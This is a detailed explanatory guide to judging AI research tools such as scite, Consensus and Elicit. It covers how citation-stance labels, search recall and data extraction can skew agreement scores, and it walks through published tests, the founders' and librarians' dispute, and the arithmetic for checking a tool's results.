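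Those averages come from the founders' 2021 paper. As Bakker and colleagues quote it, 92.6% of statements are mentioning, 6.5% supporting and 0.8% contrasting. If these were the true rates, a program that labelled every statement "mentioning" would be right 92.6% of the time without ever identifying a contrasting one. Overall accuracy is therefore much less useful than the precision and recall for each label.

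A calculation with invented error rates shows the difficulty. It compares a lenient classifier with a cautious one on 10,000 statements, 80 of which are actually contrasting.

| | Lenient | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting statements it catches | 64 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Other statements it wrongly calls contrasting | 99 of 9,920 (1%) | 10 of 9,920 (0.1%) |
| Total it shows as contrasting | 163 | 34 |
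| Precision | 39% | 71% |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |

The lenient classifier mislabels only 1% of ordinary statements as disputes, but there are so many ordinary statements that these errors outnumber the disputes it correctly identifies. The cautious classifier's labels are mostly reliable, but it misses 56 of the 80 disputes.

Scite appears to label citations cautiously. Brody's review quotes Giovanni Colavizza, an AI researcher who had analysed scite's data, saying that most citations are labelled as mentions because the classifier is "trained to be cautious". Caution seems the better choice when a label may tell thousands of readers that someone has contradicted a paper. But it makes a low contrasting count weak evidence that nobody disagrees. The true share of contrasting citations could also be higher than 0.8%, which is only the share that scite labelled as contrasting.

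Even a paper with 200 citation statements would have only 13 supporting and fewer than 2 contrasting statements on average. If contrasting statements occurred at random at the average rate, about one such paper in five would have none, so their absence is not unusual.

Across scite's whole database, supporting statements make up 89% of all supporting and contrasting statements (6.5 divided by 7.3). An assistant that reports "89% of the citations that take a position support this paper" is therefore describing an average paper, though most readers would take it as strong approval.

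### Explicit disagreement is rare in any case

Contrasting labels may be rare because scite misses disagreement or because researchers rarely express it in their papers. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, provide a check that doesn't depend on scite's classifier. They searched about 145 million citing sentences, from nearly 4.8 million articles in Elsevier journals, for words that signal disagreement.

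They combined 13 signal terms, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "no consensus", with words such as "studies" or "results" to make 65 search queries. For nearly every query, they drew 50 sentences at random, and two of the seven researchers judged whether each sentence expressed a real scientific disagreement. The pairs agreed 85.5% of the time. About 95% of the sampled sentences containing "no consensus" expressed a real disagreement, compared with only 20% of those found by searching for "contrast" alone.

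Lamers and colleagues kept the 23 queries that were right at least 80% of the time. These matched 455,625 sentences, or 0.31% of the total. They compare this with the 0.8% reported by scite's developers and the 2.4% found in an earlier study of negative references in articles from an immunology journal. The studies used different methods and definitions, so the three figures don't measure the same quantity, but all are low. Scite's classifier may miss many disputes, but even a perfect one would probably find them in only a small share of citations.

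The 0.31% is an undercount, as Lamers and colleagues acknowledge. They discarded every query that produced too many false hits, and they looked at single sentences, so they missed any disagreement that becomes clear only in the next sentence. Researchers also disagree without using any of the words in the queries, or by not citing a paper.

Their definition is wider than scite's in one respect, though, because it includes sentences that report a controversy without taking part in it, such as "There remains controversy in the scientific literature over whether coffee causes cancer". Such a sentence presents no new evidence, so under the founders' rule it should count as mentioning. This is a problem for anyone who uses scite to find out whether a claim is settled, because some of the clearest statements that it is unsettled will be among the mentions.

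The rate also varies by field, from 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities to 0.41% in biomedicine and health, 0.29% in the life and earth sciences, 0.15% in the physical sciences and engineering, and 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. The tenfold gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because political scientists write about debates and conflicts as subjects, and the search picked up some of those sentences. Even so, a contrasting citation is more unusual for a mathematics paper than for a sociology paper, so it makes sense to compare a paper's tally with those of other papers in the same field.

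Papers that other authors had cited in a disagreement received an average of 3.03 citations the following year, against an expected 3.08, so a paper's citation count gives almost no sign that it has been disputed. Of review articles, 24.6% contained at least one disagreement sentence, compared with 3.5% of all publications. A recent review is therefore a good place to look for disputes, whatever scite shows.

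### The librarians' test

Bakker and colleagues tested scite on citations they had collected for another project, on how often systematic reviews in pharmacy rely on retracted papers. They started with 1,396 retracted publications, 312 of which had been cited 32,559 times in total. Two reviewers screened the citing works and kept only evidence syntheses, mostly systematic reviews. That left 324 references to retracted papers in 286 reviews. Scite had no record of 11 of the cited articles, so the test covered 313 references.

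For 97 of these (31%), scite had the retracted paper but not the review's citation of it. For another 118 (38%), it had a record of the citation but left it unclassified because it had no access to the full text. Only the remaining 98 (31%) had a label, so more than two thirds of the citations were missing from the tallies.

The librarians then judged the 98 labelled citations themselves. They counted a citation as supporting if the review included the retracted paper among its studies without noting the retraction or seriously criticizing the research. They counted it as contrasting if the review described the paper as retracted or discussed concerns about it, and as mentioning if the review referred to the paper only in passing.

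| Librarians' judgment | Scite: supporting | Scite: mentioning | Scite: contrasting | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 40 | 0 | 42 | 0.05 |
| Mentioning | 0 | 39 | 0 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2 | 96 | 0 | 98 | |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.0 | | |

Scite and the librarians agreed on 41 of the 98 citations, or 42%. In every disagreement, scite chose "mentioning" where the librarians saw support or criticism. Scite's precision for "supporting" was perfect, but it used that label only twice. It never used "contrasting", so its precision for that label can't be calculated and is set to 0.0 by convention.

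The procedure probably didn't cause the disagreement. The librarians looked up scite's label before recording whether they agreed, and seeing someone else's answer usually makes people more likely to agree with it. They also reviewed all the judgments together. The sample is a larger worry because retraction is rare and extreme, which the librarians list as a limitation.

The researchers wanted to know how many reviews had relied on retracted research. They judged that 42 of the 98 citations did, while scite's labels showed 2.

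### The founders' reply and the librarians' answer

Rife and colleagues welcomed outside testing but argued that this test had not measured what scite labels, which is whether a statement presents evidence for or against the cited paper. They wrote that whether a review's authors noticed a retraction shows only what those authors knew. They also objected to a sample made up entirely of retracted papers in systematic reviews. The literature contained about 64,000 retractions at the time, while scite's database contained more than 6.4 million contrasting citations, so most scientific disputes do not involve retraction.

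The reply's four authors disclose that they all work for Research Solutions, which owns scite, and hold shares in the company. That is a good reason to want independent confirmation of their view of the tool's accuracy. It doesn't weaken their point about definitions, because anyone can check that by comparing the two sets of rules.

Suppose a review contains the sentence "Fourteen trials met our criteria [12–25]", and reference 17 is a retracted trial. The librarians would count this citation as supporting, provided the review didn't criticise the trial, because the trial's data went into the results. Scite's rule would make it a mention because the sentence contains no finding, and both labels would be correct by their own definitions.

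The reply's examples are much weaker than its argument. It offered three citations that, in the founders' view, the librarians would have labelled differently from scite. In Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025), in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al*, the librarians took them one at a time:

- The first cited paper, on magnesium and Alzheimer's disease in mice, does not seem to have been retracted. Its authors had withdrawn a 2013 paper with nearly the same title and apparently published a corrected version in 2014, and the founders seem to have confused the two.
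- In the second, the founders mixed up the citing paper and the retracted one. The librarians also checked the passage and found that they would have labelled it as mentioning, as scite did.
- The third came from a study of retractions in Brazil. The librarians declined to say how they would have labelled it, because a paper about retractions uses its citations for a different purpose.

None of the three shows a real difference between the two methods. The first also illustrates the matching problem, since even scite's founders confused two papers with the same lead author and almost the same title.

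On the main point, the librarians answered that inclusion in a systematic review is itself an evaluation, because reviewers select studies, appraise their quality and decide whether the data are fit to use. They added that they had tried to follow the definitions in the 2021 paper, and that they did not count a citation as support if, for example, the review included the study but heavily criticised its methods.

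This is a reasonable account of what inclusion means, but it doesn't reconcile the two definitions. Passing a quality check doesn't confirm a study's result, and a review can include a sound trial whose result contradicts all the others. The librarians' companion study, *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications*, also suggests that they understood the labels differently from the founders. It matched scite's terms to positive, negative and neutral sentiment. The founders reject that reading when they classify an attack on Wakefield as a mention.

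One sentence in the librarians' answer conflicts with their own data. Citing the 2023 paper, they wrote that the majority of citations in their study "were classified as mentioning, as they were by Scite". That paper reports that the librarians themselves judged 42 citations to be supporting, 39 mentioning and 17 contrasting, so mentions were only 40% of the total. Scite did label a majority, 96, as mentions. The sentence makes the librarians' and scite's classifications sound more alike than they were, so the 2023 counts are the ones to use.

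### What remains unknown

The exchange doesn't establish how well scite follows its own rules. Testing that would require having people label a fresh sample of statements under the founders' definitions, without seeing scite's labels, and then comparing the two sets. In 2025 the founders wrote that such a test would have to come from future work, and meanwhile referred readers to their own 2021 paper for accuracy figures. That paper uses the founders' definitions, but the people who wrote it also built the tool. The founders describe outside investigations as "free from the biased attachment that comes with developing a new tool".

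So the librarians' recall of 0.05 shouldn't be quoted as scite's general rate for finding support. Many of the 40 supporting citations they counted as missed would probably be mentions under scite's rule. Some of the 17 contrasting ones would too, where the review only noted a retraction. Others might still count as contrasting, because the librarians also used that label when a paper's findings differed from those of comparable studies for no clear reason, which is close to scite's own definition.

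The founders' reply did not dispute that citations were missing. Scite has added texts since the librarians collected their data, so the share of citations without a label may have fallen from 69%. A user can roughly estimate scite's coverage of a paper by comparing the number of citing works in scite with the number in another index, then checking how many of the works in scite have a labelled statement.

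Newer studies of other systems show how much the results depend on which kind of error a classifier tends to make. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) compared a language model's labels with one human annotator's on 150 passages and found that they agreed on 82.7% about whether the attitude was positive, negative or neutral. The model's errors ran in the opposite direction from those the librarians found in scite. It labeled as positive 16 of the 74 passages (22%) that the human considered neutral. In a collection like scite's, where about 9,260 of every 10,000 statements are mentions, the same error rate would produce about 2,000 false positives, three times the 650 statements that scite labels as supporting. This comparison is rough because the passages and definitions differ, but it shows why 83% agreement on a small test set doesn't guarantee a usable tally.

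Two systems can also use the same label names but define them differently. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had a language model sort citations in papers on language processing into scite's three categories, supporting, contrasting and mentioning. But it defined "contrasting" to include citations of competing approaches and of baselines that the new paper improves on. Under that definition, a paper presenting a faster algorithm would contrast with every slower one it used for comparison, even if nobody doubts that the older results are correct. A count of "contrasting citations" from an AI assistant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the label was defined.

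If a paper matters to a decision, it is usually worth reading the citation statements as well as the tally. The contrasting statements are few enough to read in full. Searching the mentions for "controvers", "no consensus", "retracted" and "replicat" will find many of the passages where authors report a dispute without adding their own evidence.

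## Checking whether the tool found the right papers

A tool can label every paper correctly and still be far off in its estimate of support if it finds a larger share of the papers on one side. Suppose 100 papers have tested a claim, of which 50 support it and 50 oppose it. A tool that finds 40 of the supporting papers and 20 of the opposing ones will show 67% support. A tool that finds only 20 of each will correctly show 50%, although it has missed 60 papers.

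So the number of missing papers matters less than whether they differ from the ones the tool found. They often do, because the things that make a paper hard to find, such as its age, its publisher or the wording of its abstract, can be related to its conclusion. (Publication bias is a separate problem, which no search of published papers can fix.)

### Where papers drop out

The flow diagram from Tay's Deep Search in Consensus makes it possible to count the losses at each stage.

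| Stage | Papers left | Papers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 queries, plus citation searching | 1,047 | Unknown |
| Removal of duplicates and papers without abstracts | 714 | 333 |
| Removal of papers with low relevance | 573 | 141 |
| Ranking and selection of the top 50 | 50 | 523 |

The diagram starts with the hits, so it doesn't count the relevant papers that the queries missed. Of the 333 papers lost next, the duplicates don't matter, but the papers without abstracts might. Letters to the editor often have no abstract, and in some fields much of the criticism appears in those letters. The 141 papers with low relevance could include a trial of six after-school activities, one of which was chess, because its abstract would be mostly about the other five.

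By far the largest loss comes at the end, among papers that had already passed the relevance check. Tay mentions a hypothesis from the makers of Undermind, a rival search tool, that a search of this kind has probably found 80–98% of the relevant papers once it has evaluated 150 to 300. He calls this a big "if", but if it is true, his run had probably found most of the relevant literature before Consensus cut the results to 50 papers. A tool can therefore search thoroughly and still base its score on a small and unusual part of what it found.

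The signals that Consensus uses to choose the 50 can also favour one side of a question. Tay points out that older papers with positive results often have more citations than the recent papers that refute them. He adds that high-impact journals prefer novel and surprising findings, which are more likely to fail when someone repeats the study. Both tendencies would favour papers that support a claim. The preference for recent papers has the opposite effect, and a user can't tell which effect is stronger for a given question without testing it. One test is to use the year filter to run the question separately for older and newer papers. If the older papers mostly support the claim and the newer ones mostly contradict it, the combined score depends heavily on how the tool ranks them.

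Missing text affects the search as well as the labels. If a tool has only a paper's abstract, it can't match a result that appears only in a table in the full text. For *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* (2026), a review that maps the research on its subject, Elicit ranked 5,000 records about young people and put forward 20, but it had no full text for ten of them. The reviewers thought six of the ten might be relevant and fetched them by hand. None of the six was direct evidence, so the missing text did little harm in this case, but the reviewers had to read the papers to find that out.

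The wording of the question also affects which papers the tool finds. "What are the benefits of chess for children?" is closer in meaning to papers that report benefits than "How does chess training affect school marks?" is. Undermind asks the user several clarifying questions before it searches, which Tay finds useful in an unfamiliar field, whereas Consensus starts Deep Search immediately. But Consensus lists the queries it ran, so a user can check whether they were all worded as if the effect exists.

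Finally, the same question can produce different papers on different runs, as Tay found with Consensus. *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche* (Klerings, 2025), a review of tests of AI searching, reports that Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025) also got different results from Elicit with an unchanged prompt in *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*. Running a question three times is an easy way to measure this variation. If the score is 62% on one run and 74% on the next, "most of the papers it found" is a better description than "74%", which is too exact.

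### A search for 102 known articles

It is usually impossible to tell how many papers a search missed, because nobody knows how many relevant papers exist. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, avoided this problem by choosing a subject that Schultz had already catalogued. In an earlier review, he had collected 102 peer-reviewed articles, published from 1968 to 2023, that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe.

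In late July and early August 2026, the researchers used the same prompt to ask five general AI tools for articles containing the phrase. Three were online assistants in their research modes. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can operate a web browser.

| Tool | Articles found, of 102 |
|---|---|
| Codex | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 |
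| Gemini Deep Research | 16 |
| Claude Code | 15 |
| Claude, web interface | 7 |
| All five together | 57 |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so the other 19 may include some of the 45 that appear to be missing from every list.

The researchers then tested how much access mattered by running the two coding agents without a library login and again after signing in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Codex rose from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from the 62 articles in Wiley journals, where Codex rose from 21 to 53 and Claude Code from 12 to 53.

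Subscriptions may not explain the whole gain, because the login also gave the agents access to websites that had been blocking them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Without the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which the site didn't block, found 8. Someone who saw only Claude Code's list could easily have concluded that the society's journals had published nothing on the subject.

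Together, the five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. They found 13 of the 35 articles in *Weather*, partly because Wiley provides the journal's articles from before about 2005 as scanned images, whose text can't be searched. If one side of a dispute had published mainly in *Weather* in the 1990s, these searches would have under-represented it.

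None of the five tools produces an agreement score, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to Consensus or Elicit. Consensus and Elicit search a prepared index instead of opening publishers' websites one by one, so a site that blocks automated visitors affects them differently. Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran each tool only once, on one topic. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, so most of them wouldn't belong in a count for and against a claim about it. The other 18 discuss it in depth and are a closer comparison, and each tool found between 4 and 12 of those.

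As with other search tools, the papers an AI tool finds depend on the text it can search. For the same phrase, Web of Science returned 11 results and Google Scholar 183, because Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, while Google Scholar covers full texts. Consensus also can't search the full text of most paywalled papers, even if the user has a library login.

### Elicit and Consensus against published reviews

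A published systematic review can serve as a benchmark in the same way, since it lists the studies its authors found and accepted. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, used four health reviews. In February and March 2025, they entered each review's question into Elicit's paid Review mode, which picks the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant and screens their titles and abstracts. They adjusted the screening criteria to match each original review. When Elicit suggested a study that the review didn't contain, they worked with the review's authors to decide whether it qualified.

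They report sensitivity, which is another word for recall. The total in the table includes the qualifying studies that only Elicit found.

| Subject of the review | Relevant studies known | Found by the original search | Found and kept by Elicit | Elicit's sensitivity | Elicit's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 56 | 16 | 27.6% | 42.1% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 50 | 13 | 25.5% | 43.3% |
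| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 52 | 48 | 36 | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 | 16 | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Elicit's average sensitivity was 39.5%, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. Its average precision was much higher, at 41.8% against 7.55%, but this comparison favors Elicit because its precision was measured after screening, whereas the reviews' precision was measured on raw search results that people still had to screen. In the vaping case, 27 of Elicit's 500 papers were relevant, a precision of 5.4%, compared with 14.7% for the original search.

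Elicit missed more papers in searching than in screening. The four reviews had included 195 studies. Elicit left 91 of them out of its top 500 and discarded another 34 in screening, so 70 remained. Semantic Scholar, the index Elicit searched, held 76 of the 91 missing from the top 500. Lau and Golder therefore blame Elicit's searching more than its coverage, which seems right. A user who finds a paper in a tool's index can't assume that the tool will use it.

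Screening was also erratic. Elicit accepted nine physical activity studies from before 2015, although the criteria excluded them. It retrieved one article twice as separate records, scored them 4.1 and 4.8, and accepted only the second.

But Elicit also found 11 relevant studies that the original searches had missed. Four of these were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the two main medical databases, had indexed. So a tool that misses most of the literature can still add to a careful search if it covers different sources.

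Other tests had similar results. Lau and Golder report that when Bernard and colleagues used Elicit in April 2023, they found only 3 of the 17 studies in a published review. Klerings covers the evidence up to August 2025 and gives average recall rates of 19.6% to 43.5% for Elicit and Consensus. Only two of the studies behind that range tested Consensus. One of them, *Artificial intelligence versus human researcher performance for systematic literature searches* (Seth, Lim and colleagues, 2025), compared it with a manual search on surgery for arthritis at the base of the thumb. The AI tools found nothing that the manual search had missed, and the researchers judged Consensus less comprehensive.

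That is thin evidence about Consensus, and it predates the system of agents the company introduced in October 2025. Tay has since given Deep Search three retrieval tests of increasing difficulty, and it passed them all, but he calls the tests quick and dirty. Search strategies written by people also miss relevant papers. Klerings cites a median recall of 88% for them, with a range from 65% to 100%.

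### What Elicit reports about itself

Elicit's own figures are far higher. *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review* (Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean recall of 95.0% for a search tested against 888 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews in health care. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and four for the drug company Pfizer. Elicit also advertises 95% recall on its systematic review product page.

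Part of the gap may be real progress, since Lau and Golder ran their searches in early 2025. But the two tests also measured different things. Tang and colleagues counted only studies with a DOI, the permanent identifier that most recent articles have, which leaves out some of the hardest studies to find. They also don't give the search's precision or the length of the result lists, and a longer list will include more of the relevant papers. Elicit's product can now gather up to 40,000 papers, compared with the 500 that Lau and Golder had to work with. A search could have 95% recall over a list of thousands and still put few of the relevant papers among its first 50.

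The two sides can be compared more directly on screening. In its 2025 evaluation, *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review*, the company reported that Elicit kept 93.6% of the relevant papers. In Lau and Golder's four cases, it kept 70 (67%) of the 104 included studies it had retrieved. The company attributed half of the errors in its evaluation to badly generated screening criteria, but Lau and Golder corrected the criteria where they saw a mismatch. Neither result establishes how well Elicit will do on a new question, so it makes sense to test the search that produced a score.

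### Searching for papers that should be there

The quickest test is to list a few papers known to bear on the claim and check whether the tool found them. In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, Tay argues that evaluators should require a tool to retrieve the right papers before considering anything else, and should replace some of their impressions with small practical tests.

The test papers have to come from a source other than the tool, such as a textbook, a specialist or the reference list of a recent article. Famous papers make the test too easy. The five tools in the Spanish plume study found three of the four articles that matter most to the subject, but only 57 of all 102. The test is better if it includes some older, little-cited and paywalled papers, and about as many papers that oppose the claim as support it.

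Even a short list can be informative. A tool that finds 40% of the relevant papers has about a 1% chance of finding all five in a random sample, while one that finds 80% has a 33% chance. Comparing how many papers it finds on each side is just as useful. If the tool finds four of five supporting papers and one of five opposing ones, its score probably leans towards support, although ten papers are too few to say by how much.

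When a paper is missing from the results, the user can search for its exact title. If the tool still can't find it, the paper is probably not in the index, and others from the same journal may be missing too. If the title search finds the paper, the problem is the ranking or the wording of the question, and a narrower question may bring up the paper.

### Asking the question in reverse

The next check is to search for the opposite of the claim, which works in Consensus and Elicit as well as LeapSpace. A question in sceptics' words, such as "Do the benefits of chess training disappear when the control group does another activity?", works better than adding "not" to the claim. Adding "not" may change the results little, because a semantic search can treat "chess improves marks" and "chess does not improve marks" as similar.

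The reversed search is useful mainly for the new papers it brings in. Suppose the original question returns 20 papers, and 15 of them (75%) support the claim while 5 oppose it. The reversed question also returns 20, but 11 of them are already on the list. If 2 of the 9 new papers support the claim and 7 oppose it, the combined list has 17 for and 12 against, and support falls to 59%. The user has to judge every paper against the original claim, because a "yes" to the reversed question usually means a "no" to the original one.

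The 16-point drop shows that the first score depended heavily on how the user worded the question. The combined score isn't necessarily accurate, since the second search is biased in the opposite direction. If the reversed search had added only one or two new papers, the original list would look much more reliable.

### Using an existing systematic review

If a systematic review of the question exists, its list of included studies is a much better benchmark than a handful of remembered papers. The user can find such a review by filtering Consensus for systematic reviews or searching the Cochrane Library, and then count how many of the included studies the tool found. If the review included 25 studies and the tool found 9, the tool's recall against the review is 36%.

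This comparison can be unfair if the review covers a narrower question than the one given to the tool, for example children under 12 rather than all children. It can also be unfair if the tool found studies published after the review's search date. Finding those newer papers is often the best reason to use the tool. The user can start with the review's list and add any relevant newer papers the tool found.

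### Running a second tool

When no review exists, a second search can give a rough estimate of how many papers are missing. This method, called capture-recapture, is also used by ecologists to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose one tool finds 30 relevant papers and another finds 24, and 18 papers appear on both lists. The first tool has found 18 of the second tool's 24 papers, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the relevant papers, its 30 papers are three quarters of the total, and the total is 40. In general:

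estimated total = (papers found by A × papers found by B) ÷ papers found by both

Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of papers they share gives an estimated total of 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40 relevant papers. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different papers, so about four are missing. The user has to remove irrelevant papers from both lists before doing this calculation. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45, even if chance is the only source of error.

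In Lau and Golder's vaping case, the original search found 56 relevant reviews and Elicit found 16, with 14 in common, which gives an estimated total of 64. The two searches together found 58, so about six were probably still missing. On that estimate, the original search's sensitivity was 88% rather than the reported 96.6%.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to find a paper the first found than one the first missed. Consensus and Elicit don't meet that condition. The EPPI Centre, a systematic-review research unit in London, notes that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all depend heavily on Semantic Scholar, and asks how much independent searching a user gains by running all three.

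The estimate is too low when both tools search the same index and that index is missing relevant papers. Suppose there are 60 relevant papers, but the index holds only 40 of them. One tool finds 30 of the 40 and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The formula gives 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40, which is the number of relevant papers in the index and leaves out the other 20.

Similar ranking lowers the estimate further. If both tools rank much-cited papers highly, they will tend to find the same ones. The overlap might then be 22 instead of 18, which would lower the estimate to about 33, even though the index alone holds 40. The Spanish plume study shows that overlap is weak evidence that tools have found most of the papers. The five tools' lists had 120 entries for only 57 different articles, so each article appeared on about two lists on average, yet up to 45 others appeared on none.

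For these reasons, the estimate from two similar tools is best read as a minimum. A second search is more informative if it uses a different source of text, such as Google Scholar, a subject database like PubMed, or scite. But two searches can also overlap less than independent searches would. If one tool is good at finding old papers and the other at finding new ones, they will share few papers and the estimate will be too high.

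The estimate also shows how much the missing papers could change a score. Suppose 27 of the 36 papers found support the claim (75%). If four papers are missing, true support could be as low as 68% (if all four oppose the claim) or as high as 78% (if all four support it). If the true total is 60, 24 papers are missing and the range is 45% to 85%.

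## Checking whether the tool read the papers correctly

A tool that has found the right papers can still give them the wrong labels, and a reader can't see this from the score.

### Four common misreadings

One possible error is treating a background sentence as a finding. Papers usually begin by describing earlier work, and so do many abstracts. A trial of chess lessons might open with "Chess improves children's concentration" and then report that the pupils' concentration did not change. A tool that relies on the opening sentence would label the paper "yes". If the earlier study is also on the list, the tool would count its result twice.

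A tool can misread "no significant effect" as "no effect". Suppose a trial gives chess lessons to 75 pupils and ordinary lessons to another 75, and the chess group does better by 0.2 standard deviations. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) runs from about −0.12 to 0.52. The interval includes zero, so the researchers report no significant effect, but it also includes 0.5, which would be a large benefit for a school programme, so the trial doesn't settle whether chess helps. If a trial of 10,000 pupils found an effect of 0.01, its interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.05, which would be good evidence that chess makes little or no difference. Both abstracts could say "no significant effect", and a tool could label both papers "no".

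A paper can also answer a slightly different question. For "Does caffeine improve memory in older adults?", a search may bring up a study of caffeine and memory in students, and another of caffeine and reaction times in older adults. Both match most of the question and may report a clear benefit, but neither tested memory in older adults.

Finally, an abstract may overstate the study's results. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers may lead the abstract with that one and report the other nine only in a table. A tool that has only the abstract, as Consensus probably does for most paywalled papers, can read it correctly and still mislabel the study.

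### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose that the correct label is "yes" for 90% of the papers on a claim and "no" for the other 10%. The tool correctly labels 85% of the yes papers and 80% of the no papers, and gives the rest the opposite label. Out of 100 papers, it labels 76.5 of the 90 yes papers and 2 of the 10 no papers "yes". The display therefore shows 78.5% yes instead of the correct 90%.

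In general, if *T* is the true share of yes papers, *a* is the share of yes papers that the tool recognises and *b* is the share of no papers that it recognises, the displayed share *D* is:

*D* = *T* × *a* + (1 − *T*) × (1 − *b*)

The same error rates have different effects at different levels of true support.

| True share of yes | Displayed share of yes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 78.5% |
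| 70% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 30% | 39.5% |
| 10% | 26.5% |
| 0% | 20% |

These errors make a nearly unanimous literature look divided and a claim with almost no support appear to have some. At these error rates, the tool displays the correct percentage only when true support is about 57%. When most papers agree, random mislabelling makes a claim look less settled than it is, whereas the usual worry is that a tool makes it look more settled.

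The mistakes are also concentrated in the smaller group. In the first example, the tool labels 21.5 papers "no", but 13.5 of them actually support the claim. Nearly two thirds of the "no" labels are therefore wrong, compared with less than 3% of the "yes" labels, so the papers labeled "no" are the best place to start checking.

Someone who knows the error rates can work backwards from the display:

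*T* = (*D* − (1 − *b*)) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.785 − 0.20) ÷ 0.65 = 0.90. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the tool actually recognises 80% of yes papers instead of 85%, the same display of 78.5% implies true support of 97.5%. If it recognises 90%, true support is 83.6%. The formula can also give impossible results. A display of 90% would imply that 108% of the papers support the claim, which means that the assumed rates don't fit this set of papers or that chance has affected the result. Chance matters a good deal in small sets. With 18 yes papers and 2 no papers, the tool would classify about 16 as yes on average, but one or two more or fewer would be normal.

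The formula also assumes that there are only two labels and that the same pair of error rates applies to every paper. Consensus has four labels, so a full correction would require twelve error rates, one for each combination of a paper's true position and a wrong label. The rates probably also differ between papers the tool read in full and those for which it had only the abstract. For most users, the formula is more useful for seeing how far off a score could be than for correcting it.

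### How accurately Elicit extracts data

Elicit has the most published tests of reading accuracy among these tools, and the results depend heavily on what the testers asked it to extract. In its own 2025 evaluation, Elicit reported 94% accuracy against 128 carefully checked answers to standard columns such as "Participant count" and "Study design". A language model marked Elicit's answers, given both the correct answer and the paper's text. The company had earlier found that such marking agreed with manual marking 89% of the time, so the marker's error rate could be larger than the 6% error rate it was measuring.

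The same evaluation describes a check by VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit for a review of educational interventions. The firm counted 1,502 correct extractions and 9 incorrect ones, an accuracy of 99.4%. In a larger comparison, Tang and colleagues, half of whom work for Elicit, measured 95.6% accuracy over 319 tasks from 28 Cochrane reviews. Those tasks covered the studies' methods, participants and interventions, but not their findings. The 96% accuracy that Elicit advertises for its systematic review product doesn't cover findings either.

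This gap matters because a stance label is a judgement about findings. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of field in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*. In August and September 2024 they uploaded 20 randomised trials to Elicit and compared its answers with summaries that trained health researchers had written for a nursing database. In the table, "incomplete" means that Elicit's answer partly matched the researchers' summary but lacked important information.

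| Field | More than the human summary | Equal | Incomplete | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Participant count | 20% | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| Study objectives | 15% | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| Outcome measured | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Sample characteristics | 45% | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Interventions | 5% | 10% | 70% | 15% |
| Intervention effects | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

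Elicit seldom gave a wrong answer, but for 19 of the 20 trials its account of the effects left out something important. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a shorter answer isn't necessarily inaccurate, since Elicit may have chosen different details than the human did. For a stance label, though, an omission can be as bad as a mistake. If a trial improved pain but not sleep or mobility, an answer that mentions only pain can cause a mixed result to be labeled "yes".

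The test is also two years old. Elicit could not read figures then, but the company now advertises extraction from tables, charts and diagrams, so the tool's answers about effects may have become more complete.

Not every study finds results harder to extract than simple facts. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between types of data in articles from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences. They had adjusted their instructions to Elicit over up to five rounds, which may have evened out the differences. Of 90 instructions, 70 passed the target of 87% accuracy on the articles used to develop them, but accuracy tended to fall on new articles. A column that works well on the first eight papers therefore still needs checking on later ones.

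They also repeated extractions from different user accounts. The values agreed 90% of the time, but the supporting quotations matched in only 46% of cases and the explanations in 30%. Elicit can apparently extract the same value from different passages. This is sometimes harmless, since a paper may report its sample size in three places. For a finding, it is worth checking whether the quoted passage establishes the result.

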